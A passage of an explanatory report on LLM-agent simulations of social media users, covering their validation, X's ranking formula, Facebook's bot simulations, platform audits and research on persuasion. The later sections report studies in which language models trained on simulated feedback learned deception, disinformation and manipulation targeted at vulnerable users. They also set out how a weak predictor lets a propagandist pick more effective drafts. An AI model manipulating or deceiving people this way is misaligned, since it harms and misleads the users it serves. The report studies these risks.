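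The researchers found no comparable human experiment for the other two changes, including the one with by far the largest effect. In the unmodified feed, 70% of the agents' engagement went to the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas each agent received all 40 posts in a single prompt. Language models are known to treat items in a long prompt differently depending on their position. The 40.8% figure may therefore reflect how GPT-4o-mini processes a list more than how people read one, and the researchers advise caution about its size.

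The analysis also left out 1,165 agents that never reacted to anything. If the five groups started with 3,000 agents each, this removed about 18% of the agents with the unmodified feed but only 4 to 6% of those in each other group. An experiment on people would normally include everyone in the analysis as part of their assigned group, because changing the feed can affect who becomes active.

### How large are the errors in size?

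Other comparisons with real experiments show that the errors can be very large. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) recreated an experiment in which Facebook showed voting messages to 61 million people. Like the real users, the 20,000 simulated agents reacted more strongly to a message naming other users who planned to vote than to a general reminder. But the direct effect on turnout in the simulation was 3.9 percentage points, ten times the 0.39 points found on Facebook.

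The simulation made the opposite error for social influence. On Facebook, the message produced about 4.7 extra votes through friends for every extra vote it produced directly, compared with about 0.4 in the simulation. Shirani and Bayati point out that their agents saw the message over a much longer period than Facebook users did, had nothing else competing for their attention and never met face to face. These differences may explain the errors, but any simulated platform will differ from real life in similar ways.

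*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) provides a broader test, using 67 past marketing experiments from a large online shop. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows people one of two versions and compares the results. Each experiment was simulated with 1,000 agents, each given the behavioural profile of a real customer who had taken part. The simulations got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less useful for deciding whether to launch the new version, mainly because the predicted effects were far too large. Their launch decisions agreed with the real data 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

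Hut and Masoero then corrected the agents' predictions using each customer's behaviour before the experiment. This reduced the squared error about 77-fold in the 16 tests where they tried it. But most of the real effects were small, so almost any correction that shrinks the predictions towards zero would reduce the error a lot. The improvement doesn't show that the agents got better at picking the winning version.

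Simulated effects can also be too small, so there is no standard factor for correcting them. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses 417 experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors a headline that asked a question or one that didn't. According to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, GPT-4o-mini's raw predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect on clicks.

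The researchers could correct the Upworthy predictions by learning how they related to real clicks in past tests. A straight-line correction failed, but more flexible methods brought the estimate within sampling error of the human result. According to Spotify, such a correction works in a new experiment only if the language model's prediction captures everything about the change that affects people, and the relationship between predictions and behaviour stays the same. The taste model in the two-slot example fails the second condition. Its predictions need no correction on the old feed, where every joke is in the lower slot, but are badly wrong once a joke moves to the top.

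Spotify describes headlines as a nearly ideal case for simulation, since they are short and language models have seen a great many of them. A new layout or ranking algorithm is much less like anything in the historical data. Simulation is still useful for discarding weak ideas before a real test, because predicting the direction of an effect correctly 70% of the time may be good enough for that purpose.

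### The language model or the public?

If a simulation mainly reflects the language model behind it, giving the agents more varied personas won't make it much more realistic. To separate the effects of model and persona, Roytburg and Ippolito mixed agents that ran on different language models and rotated which model played which persona. In 214 simulations with 20 to 40 agents each, they measured how much of the variation in comments per post was explained by the author's language model and how much by the author's persona.

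| Language models in the mix | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when it ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when it ran on Mistral's Magistral-Small. A classifier could identify the model from word use alone 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. The persona result was 14 times better than chance, so the personas did affect the writing, even though they had little effect on popularity.

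The increase from 10.2% to 31.7% may partly reflect which models were in each mix. The most and least popular models appeared together in one in ten of the two-model runs, three in ten of the three-model runs and all the four-model runs. That alone would make the choice of model matter more in the larger mixes.

The personas are another reason for caution, because they came from AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, and consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five posts. A long record of a real person's activity might influence an agent's behaviour more. The study also measured how much engagement agents received, not whether they reacted as a particular person would. It does show that the choice of language model can change who becomes popular on a simulated platform. When all the agents use the same model, as in the news study, researchers can detect this effect only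 by repeating the simulation with another model.

Training on real behaviour can make agents less dependent on the language model's defaults, but *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* found that the benefit varied greatly between settings. On a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with users' real replies, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.019 to 0.239 in English but only from 0.005 to 0.021 in German. The researchers recommend running simulations only in the setting where the bots were trained and tested. The German scores were probably lower because the models had seen less German, so this isn't direct evidence about new feeds. But a new feed is also a change of setting, so bots that scored well on the old feed may not score well on the new one.

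### What would be enough validation?

Most simulations are checked, if at all, against patterns in past data. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) does this unusually carefully, comparing 30 simulations of a technology forum with 30 separate month-long periods on the real one. The numbers of users and new discussions were similar, but the simulated forum had more comments and was more toxic than the real one. A check like this can expose a bad simulation, but it can't show that one that passes would respond correctly to a change in the feed, for the same reason that data from the old feed couldn't be used to distinguish the taste model from the position model.

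In a convincing test, researchers would fix the bots, prompts and language model, then publicly register the expected direction and size of each effect, with a margin of error, before anyone had seen human results. They would then make the same feed changes for randomly chosen people and compare the outcomes. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* also proposes making predictions first and testing them on people afterwards. Registering predictions matters because researchers who know the answer can adjust a simulation until it matches, and a language model's training data may describe a famous experiment.

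Correctly predicting the direction of one change would be weak evidence, since a coin toss would do so half the time. Coin tosses would get at least nine out of ten right only about 1% of the time. But if most of the changes work as their designers intended, someone who always predicted success would also do well. The bots should therefore have to beat simple forecasts, such as "no effect" or the average effect of similar changes in the past. Repeating the predictions with several language models would show how much they depend on the choice of model.

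The human experiment also has to capture how people affect one another. In Shirani and Bayati's simulation, comparing agents who received the voting message with agents who didn't gave an effect of 3.9 points, but sending the message to everyone raised turnout by 5.6 points. The comparison missed the influence that recipients had on other agents. On a real platform, researchers could reduce this problem by changing the feed for whole communities and leaving other communities' feeds unchanged.

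Passing such a test would justify trust only in predictions about similar changes. If bots correctly predicted the effect of adding more news to a feed, a platform could reasonably use them to choose between three and five extra news posts. It would still need to test hiding all follower counts on people, because the bots' success with news would be little evidence that they could predict the effect of that change.

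## Who runs simulations of users today, and what for?

Social media platforms are probably the heaviest users of behaviour prediction. When someone opens the For You feed on X, a model estimates how likely that person is to like, reply to, repost or report each candidate post. The model learned from recorded activity and predicts a particular user's actions, so it meets the definition of a behavioural bot, although X uses the predictions to rank posts, not to act on anyone's behalf. Advertisers and auditors don't have activity records for most users, and many of their bots use invented personas instead.

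### How X turns predicted actions into a ranking

X chooses which posts to show a user in two stages. First, a retrieval model turns the user's engagement history and each post from across the platform into lists of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. X adds recent posts from accounts the user follows. Then a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, uses the engagement history to estimate the probability that the user will take each type of action on each of these posts.

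The transformer handles each candidate post separately, so its prediction for one doesn't depend on the others in the batch. This makes predictions easy to store and reuse, but it also means this stage can't predict when a funny post will draw attention away from the one below it.

X then combines the probabilities into a single number:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

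X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists many of them. Suppose a feed uses these weights to rank two posts for Mara: the local reporter's post about scrapping Route 9 and a stranger's joke about buses. The probabilities below are invented.

| Action | Weight | Chance, news | Adds to score | Chance, joke | Adds to score |
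|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| like | 0.5 | 3% | 0.0150 | 10% | 0.0500 |
| repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0050 | 1% | 0.0100 |
| reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 | 0.2% | 0.0100 |
| copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.05% | 0.0100 |
| tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 | 0.1% | −0.0432 |
| **score** | | | **0.0684** | | **0.0368** |

Mara is more than three times as likely to like the joke as the news post, but the news post scores nearly twice as high, mostly because she might reply to it.

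X adjusts the scores further. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, lists several of the rules. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, so the joke drops to 0.0276. If the same author already has k higher-ranked posts in the feed, X multiplies the next one's score by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, so a second post keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. If Mara and the reporter follow each other, the weight for a reply rises from 5 to 20, which raises the news post's score to 0.2184.

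The weight for a report, −234, multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. Some readers misunderstood this and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, because the weight is 468 times the size of the weight for a like. According to Antipov, X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so the average report term is less than half the size of the average like term.

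The score is still very sensitive to predictions of rare actions. If the model put Mara's chance of tapping "not interested" in the news post at 0.2% instead of 0.05%, the post's score would fall from 0.0684 to 0.0036, well below the joke's. Outsiders' bots are worst at predicting rare actions, and there is no public Bluesky data on mutes, which X weights at −58.8.

The weights also change. Li and Gao (2026) note in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the reply weight fell from 13.5 in the code X released in 2023 to 5 in August 2026. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's AI-assisted reading of the early December 2026 release, that the weight for a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 and that the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps since August. With these two changes, the joke's original score would rise from 0.0368 to 0.0451, while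 the news post would stay at 0.0684. An activity log from August therefore reflects a somewhat different feed from the one people saw in December, even if their tastes didn't change.

### What the published code leaves out

Outsiders can now run much of this system. The August release includes the code that trains the ranking model, synthetic data, and scaled-down settings for experiments. X's head of product said people could run the ranker outside the company, in a TechCrunch interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But a model can't learn what real users do from synthetic data. Developers need X's logs for that, especially its records of which posts each user was shown.

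In the earlier example of a user who reacts to 10 posts out of 1,000, the platform can train on all 1,000, not just the 10. It can then check whether posts with a predicted 1% chance of a reply get about one reply per hundred views.

A platform also knows how a user came across a post. Antipov reports that X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post reached that person through the home feed. If members of a group chat share a link to a post and all report it, their reports shouldn't have the same effect on its ranking as reports from people who saw it in their home feeds. An outsider with a list of reports but no exposure records couldn't tell the two kinds of report apart.

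The platform can also change what people see and record the result. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes an experimental tool in X's code that assigns each pair of post and viewer to one of 100 fixed groups and can withhold the posts in a chosen percentage of those groups. The published version sets that percentage to zero. Another rule can lift a post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed. This gives X some data on posts that its normal ranking would have placed much lower. The rule doesn't choose posts entirely at random, so this isn't a clean experiment, but outsiders who study stored logs can't collect such data at all.

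### Facebook's simulated scammers

Facebook built a different kind of simulation to look for ways people could abuse its platform. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, describe this system, called WW, as a scaled-down Facebook populated by bots. The bots run on the real platform, which has hundreds of millions of lines of code. When one bot sends another a message or friend request, it uses the same back-end code as a person's request would, but calls it directly instead of going through the website or app.

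Each bot is a test user, and privacy restrictions separate it from real people. A software layer called the "mechanism" controls what the bot can see and do. Bots that only observe can potentially use real platform data, since they can't change anything. For bots that post or send messages, Facebook generates large artificial social networks that resemble real ones. Facebook also has to keep the bots' activity out of its usage statistics and stop them from overloading the live service.

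One simulation pairs scammer bots with potential victims. The scammers learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and gradually favour those that earn the most reward. Their reward depends on finding suitable targets. The targets follow rules written to reproduce how a likely victim would behave, and they don't learn.

While the scammers learn, a search program tries versions of the mechanism and scores each by how much it hinders them. One version might limit how quickly an account can act, and another might hide likely victims from strangers. Engineers can compare these versions without rewriting the platform's code. They also look for a version that ordinary users would barely notice, if at all. Ahlgren and colleagues point out that such a change could prevent scams even if nobody can tell which accounts belong to scammers.

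These scammer bots learned from rewards rather than from the logs of real scammers, so they aren't behavioural bots in the strict sense. This matters less when looking for loopholes, because finding one way around a safeguard is enough to show that it can fail. It matters much more when estimating how many people a new rule would protect, because the estimate depends on the hand-written targets, and a scammer bot could earn high rewards by exploiting a quirk in the targets' rules that no real person shares. Ahlgren and colleagues say that preventing harm to normal users requires bots that faithfully reproduce those users' responses, which they list as an open research problem. They withheld the details of the anti-scam work as sensitive and gave no figures for how well it protected people.

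Realism mattered less for finding software faults. In tests of Facebook's Messenger service, bots only had to send each other messages regularly. If a code change reduced the number of messages, engineers could investigate before the change affected users. Ahlgren and colleagues found that up to 25% of the most damaging bugs they analysed arose from interactions between users, which tests with a single simulated user would probably miss.

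Facebook (2020) said in July that the project was still at a "research-only" stage, although Ahlgren and colleagues reported that the simulator was already running continuously, with engineers on call. The company hoped the simulator would one day catch problems before they reached real people. Another proposed use was to have bots try to buy guns or drugs on the simulated platform, to see whether they could get past its safeguards. Facebook invited outside researchers to propose work on the method and received 85 submissions from 17 countries.

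### Simulated audiences for companies and governments

Companies without a platform's data can buy access to simulated customers. Simile, a startup in Palo Alto, sells "agentic twins" that businesses can survey instead of real consumers. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026) reports that Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, and that its clients include the pharmacy chain CVS and the consultancy Deloitte. Simile's stated goal is to model all eight billion people.

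Simile's *The Simulation Company* describes the agents as "based on real humans". According to Turing Post, they draw on interviews, surveys, behavioural data and data from client companies. They may depend much more on what people said in interviews than on what they did. If so, they would be closer to the survey-based digital twins described earlier than to behavioural bots built from clicks or purchases.

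Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99%. The Next Web notes that these are the company's own figures and that replacing people with simulated customers is contested. A single accuracy figure is also of little use unless the reader knows what it measures. A company could advertise the survey-based twins as either 72% or 88% accurate, depending on the measure, yet they missed about half of the behavioural effects tested. A business choosing between two advertisements needs to know how people's behaviour will differ between them, and neither figure measures that.

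Hut and Masoero's test of simulated marketing experiments is much closer to what such a business needs, though it doesn't measure Simile's accuracy. Their agents had profiles of real customers but still made launch decisions only slightly better than guessing. Real behavioural data alone therefore don't make simulated customers reliable enough to replace an experiment.

The advertising group WPP uses simulated people to find out what recommendation systems show to different kinds of user. In WPP's *Social Agents Pod*, each agent has an invented demographic and psychological profile and browses a live social media platform. Software controls the mouse and keyboard, scrolls to a post and passes its image or video, caption and account details to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model estimates the chance that the persona would scroll past, like, save, comment, follow or share. It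 also outputs a rationale and how long the agent should stay on the post.

Including "scroll past" is an advantage over the many tests that require every simulated user to react. But a language model generates the probabilities from the persona, not from any real person's activity log. WPP says that its agents browse "exactly like real users", but reports no comparison with real users. In its early results, the platform identified each agent's main interests within a single session, then started showing it related content that the agent hadn't looked for. The agents took up many of the new recommendations. WPP can check the platform's behaviour directly from the posts the agents received. The agents' reactions don't show whether people would take up the same recommendations, because the language model chose those reactions.

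The agents can also distort the feed that WPP wants to measure. The language model takes an average of 3.4 seconds to respond, and the platform records that delay as viewing time. This shrinks the relative differences between posts, although WPP expects comparisons to remain meaningful because every post gets the same delay. If a persona would spend 1 second on one post and 10 on another, adding 3.4 seconds to each turns a tenfold difference into about a threefold one. WPP plans to fix this with a small, fast model that decides whether to scroll away, and to use the slower language model only when the agent stays.

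Governments have published much less about their use of simulated audiences. DARPA's SocialSim programme is a documented case of a state funding forecasts of how information spreads. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy are about online personas and profiles of real people.

### Auditing a platform with artificial users

Auditors also use artificial accounts to measure what a platform recommends. Morosini and colleagues used their language-model accounts to compare two feeds on X for each persona. The Following feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, while X's algorithm ranks the For You feed. The algorithm amplifies a type of content if that content makes up a larger share of the For You feed than of the Following feed. During the 2024 US election, it significantly amplified political, polarising, toxic and right-leaning posts, but not left-leaning ones.

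The For You feed increased toxic content by 80.3% for left-leaning users, while the change for right-leaning users (−4.0%) was not statistically significant. X amplified right-leaning posts for users of all political leanings, which Morosini and colleagues take as evidence of a general tilt in the feed rather than personalisation. Some of the difference in toxicity could be due to a low baseline. If the accounts that left-leaning personas followed posted little toxic content, even a modest amount from strangers would be a large percentage increase.

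This kind of audit can show that a feed favours certain content, but it can't easily show why. X's published formula has no term for toxicity, yet it could still favour toxic posts if the system predicts that they are more likely to get a reply or repost. To find the cause, auditors need to examine the system's code and models.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the models and data behind it. They also checked that X's system used each piece of code, because the release included unused code left over from 2023. In 13 places they could trace no further because something was missing from the release, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer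 found that X's growing use of its language model, Grok, made inspection harder, because auditors could see where the code called Grok but not how Grok reached its answer.

X published many of its weights and filtering rules in August 2026, so some of these gaps may have closed. But outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the published code, so audits with artificial accounts are still useful because they measure the feed X delivers.

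Li and Gao took a third approach and built their own simulation of X. They reconstructed the 2023 ranking system, calibrated simulated sharing to a collection of posts about the 2024 election, and compared how different scoring rules affected posts linking to unreliable news sources. They wanted to know whether scoring posts by a weighted sum of predicted engagement itself helps such posts spread. With a sum, a high predicted chance of a like or repost can make up for a low chance of a reply. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up an average of 33.0% of engagement with posts linking to unreliable sources and 46.4% with posts linking to reliable ones.

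In their simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. They got better results with a rule that reduced a post's score unless the predicted replies and quotes reached a minimum level. In Mara's example, replies add 0.05 to the news post's score and 0.01 to the joke's. With a threshold of 0.03, the news post would keep its full score and the joke would lose some of its score, however many likes the model predicted. Li and Gao found that such a rule moved exposure away from unreliable sources without reducing overall engagement, and the result held in 46 variations of their analysis.

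These checks all used simulated users, so they can't show how people on X would respond. The rule also counts replies as a sign of thought, although an insult is a reply too. If X required predicted replies before promoting a post, people would have a reason to write posts that provoke replies, as they already do under the current formula. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, and X says in its description of the labels that predicted replies to such posts no longer count towards their ranking. Mick couldn't confirm from the public code that X had switched this exclusion on.

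## Can a simulated audience be used to find messages that manipulate people?

Simulated audiences can help someone find messages that people prefer, and predictors trained on people's opinions can make a chatbot more persuasive. There is much less evidence that bots trained on activity logs can find messages that manipulate people, meaning messages that work by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. For this to happen, the bots must predict people's reactions better than chance, and the manipulator must be able to use those predictions to choose messages or train a model to write them. The resulting messages must then work on real people, and their effect must be harmful.

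A simulated audience can fail to predict engagement, and even a correct prediction can fail to identify a message that manipulates people. For example, it might correctly predict which version of a rumour will get the most reposts, but many of those reposts may come from people making fun of it.

### Why a weak predictor can still help

Choosing between messages takes much less accuracy than predicting what one person will do. Suppose a propagandist has many drafts of a post. Each draft has a predicted response from the simulated audience and a real response that it would get from people, both measured in standard deviations from the average draft. If the two are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and rise together along a straight line) with correlation r, then

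real response = r × predicted response + an unpredictable part

The unpredictable part averages zero, so the draft with the highest predicted gain has an expected real gain of r times that prediction. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is about 2.5r standard deviations.

| Drafts compared | Best predicted response | Expected real gain, r = 0.2 | Expected real gain, r = 0.5 |
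|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 |

A predictor with r = 0.2 explains only 4% of the variation between drafts (0.2²), but the draft it ranks highest out of 100 is expected to beat the average by half a standard deviation. If the drafts average 100 reposts with a standard deviation of 20, the chosen draft would average 110. It would still do worse than the average draft about 30% of the time, so the gain is reliable only over many posts.

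A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. In the Twitter study by Martin and colleagues, models that used only a tweet's content explained less than 5% of the variation in retweets, which corresponds to a correlation of up to about 0.22. But the study compared tweets by different authors on different subjects. Drafts of a single message probably differ less, so a standard deviation, and therefore the gain, would be smaller.

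### Searching harder can backfire

The formula assumes that predictions are as trustworthy for unusual messages as for ordinary ones. But a predictor may greatly overrate some messages, and a search for the highest score will tend to find them.

Suppose one draft in 100 contains a phrase that makes the bots rank it first, while people like such drafts one standard deviation less than average. If r = 0.2 for all other drafts, picking the bots' favourite of 10 drafts would give an expected gain of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 without the flaw. Picking from 100 would give an expected loss of 0.45, because there is a 63% chance that at least one draft contains the phrase. With 1,000 drafts, the winner would almost certainly contain it. Checking the bots against people's reactions to 30 random drafts would miss the flaw about three times in four.

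Training a model to write messages that score well with the bots can make this problem worse than choosing messages from a fixed list. If a flawed phrase scores well, the model learns to write it more often, so a rare error can become common. The resulting messages may do very well in the simulation but badly with people, so a simulated gain shows only that the bots responded well to the messages.

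### *Moloch's Bargain*: models trained to win approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn from a simulated audience's choices. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on three tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be compelling but faithful to the source.

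A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated people read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to write messages like the one the majority chose. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the simulated people's thoughts. The trained and untrained models then competed on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task.

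GPT-4o-mini played all 20 members of the audience, using short biographies rather than activity logs. The biographies included those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
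|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training usually increased both approval and deception. In El and Zou's headline result for social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, which amounts to about three more posts containing disinformation in every 100. Llama's posts, however, contained less disinformation after training. In sales, Llama's 14% increase in misrepresentation was only about three extra pitches out of 1,024. The paper's headline figures for sales and elections combine approval gains from one training run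 with increases in deception from another, while each row of the table uses a single run.

"Disinformation" here means only numbers or other quantitative claims that GPT-4o identified as missing from the source, whether or not they were true. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The simulated readers saw only the two posts, not the article, so they couldn't notice the change. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise fabricated claims, which would reduce the incentive to make things up.

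The models could also win approval without becoming more deceptive. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With text feedback, the trained models' average advantage was larger in all three tasks. But across both training methods, disinformation in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign statements increased with both audiences. The side effects of training therefore depend on who the bots imitate, and a badly designed audience could reward deception that real people wouldn't.

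El and Zou tested people only on the sales task. They used 49 pairs of product descriptions, each with one description by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked participants which would make them more likely to buy. After excluding two people who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 people. Participants chose the trained model's description 520 times (56.2%), almost the same as its 55.9% win rate in the simulation.

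This is good evidence that training on even a quite crude simulated audience can produce text that people prefer. The match between the two percentages may be partly luck. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent in their significance test, although each person made about 24 of them, so the real uncertainty is larger than the test suggests. The participants also made their choices without spending any money.

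The result is much weaker evidence about deception. If the trained model's 49 descriptions were typical, only one or two contained a misrepresentation, so deception can't explain most of the model's advantage. The experiment doesn't show whether people preferred the deceptive descriptions to honest ones, or whether a political message from a model trained in the same way would change anyone's vote.

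### Simulating a change of mind

Liking a post is different from being persuaded by it, so some researchers have built simulations that track beliefs. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a persuader through conversations with a simulated listener. After each turn, the simulator generates the listener's reply, then estimates the listener's belief from the language model's internal probabilities. The persuader's reward is the change in that belief, so it gets feedback on every turn. A reward based on the final outcome can't show which argument helped.

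The simulation covers 120 scenarios in five domains, and the listener can become more or less convinced. Persuaders trained with extra feedback did better than those rewarded only for the outcome, but this feedback makes training more efficient whether or not the listener is realistic. The reward depends on a language model's simulated beliefs, so a persuader could learn arguments that work on the model but not on people.

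*Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks* (Burmester, 2026) ties simulated persuasion more closely to human behaviour. In its Twitter-like simulation, language models play both ordinary users and manipulative bots, and a separate "persuasion judge" determines how far each message moves a user's opinion. Burmester trained this judge on 46,846 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

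A delta is much closer to a record of persuasion than a like is. Still, *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes between posters who abandon their original view, those who modify it and those who merely concede a good point, so deltas may reflect very different amounts of persuasion. The posters have also asked people to change their minds and agreed to read the replies. Someone who comes across propaganda while scrolling has done neither, so a judge trained on the forum may overestimate how much a message would persuade them.

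Burmester's simulations tested manipulative bots with four styles on the topics of vaccination and climate change. Bots that sounded like scientific authorities changed opinions most and fastest, while emotional bots did worse than the control conditions. Computing limits kept the number of runs small, so the differences between styles are uncertain. The preference for scientific language may also come from the forum, whose members probably value reasoned argument more than most social media users do.

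*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024) examined how a single manipulator affected a simulated election. GPT-4o-mini agents in a fictional town used Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter, for 24 simulated hours and regularly reported whom they would vote for. One agent tried to win votes for a candidate called Bill through disinformation and other underhand methods.

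In a simulation with 20 agents, the manipulator seemed to erase the other candidate's early lead within five half-hour steps. With 100 agents, the result looked much like that of the simulation without a manipulator. Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that one account has less influence in a larger population, so the number of manipulators would have to grow with the population to have the same effect.

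The researchers ran each setting only once at each population size, so chance could explain some of the differences. The other candidate's lead also disappeared in the simulation without a manipulator, though more slowly. The agents' personas didn't come from activity logs, and the researchers didn't test any people. They present the system mainly as a way to study defences against manipulation.

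### Finding the few people who are vulnerable

A message can have a small average effect and still do serious harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get it through manipulation or deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

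This makes the problem hard to detect, because the model's average behaviour could look fine. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98⁵⁰).

These users were simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people are vulnerable or how easily a model could identify them. It does show that training can make a model manipulative without anyone asking for it, so a company that optimises for positive feedback could produce a manipulative model by accident. With behavioural bots, the risk would depend on whether they reproduce real people's weaknesses. Bots that represent only the typical member of a persona cluster might hide the most vulnerable users from both manipulators and safety testers.

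### Do messages chosen by a predictor persuade people?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this idea on people. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a political conversation with a language model.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In later conversations, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and this predictor chose one. This is best-of-n selection, with a predictor trained on people's reported opinions instead of likes and reposts.

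Choosing replies this way increased the persuasive effect of two open-weight models by 2.32 points on average. The effect of the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate successful past conversations gave no significant gain. A predictor can therefore make a fairly small model more persuasive, at least when the predictor has learned from tens of thousands of relevant conversations.

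For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the predictor has less to choose from. This agrees with the calculation above, where the gain shrinks if the drafts are nearly alike.

The selected replies were also slightly less accurate. In the open-weight models, the share of claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. But inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

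Persuasion was more closely related to the number of factual claims, true or false. Across different prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The predictor added about 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The predictor probably also learned to recognise other features of persuasive replies.

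Maximising persuasion reduced accuracy further. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training had an average persuasive effect of 15.9 points, but 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% across all conditions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may understate what current ones can do.

The setting probably made persuasion easier than it would be on social media. Participants were paid, and their conversations with the persuasive models lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would choose to have such long political discussions with an AI in everyday life. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and a post in a feed is usually much shorter than that. However, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect was still present a month later.

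This experiment supports the claim that a predictor can choose replies that change people's opinions. It doesn't show that a bot trained on activity logs could do the same, because the logs record reactions rather than opinions.

### How much does personalisation add?

A behavioural bot's apparent advantage is that it could help tailor a message to one person. The evidence on whether tailoring makes political messages more persuasive is mixed. In the largest study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also personal details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. In the open-weight models, choosing replies with the predictor added about five times as much as personalisation did on average.

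Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran an earlier test with 8,587 people in the US, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. It tailored some messages to up to nine of the participant's characteristics, such as age, religion and party. Other messages used incorrect characteristics or none.

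| Message | Average shift in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| tailored to the participant's characteristics | 4.83 |
| tailored to incorrect characteristics | 3.12 |
| not tailored | 6.20 |

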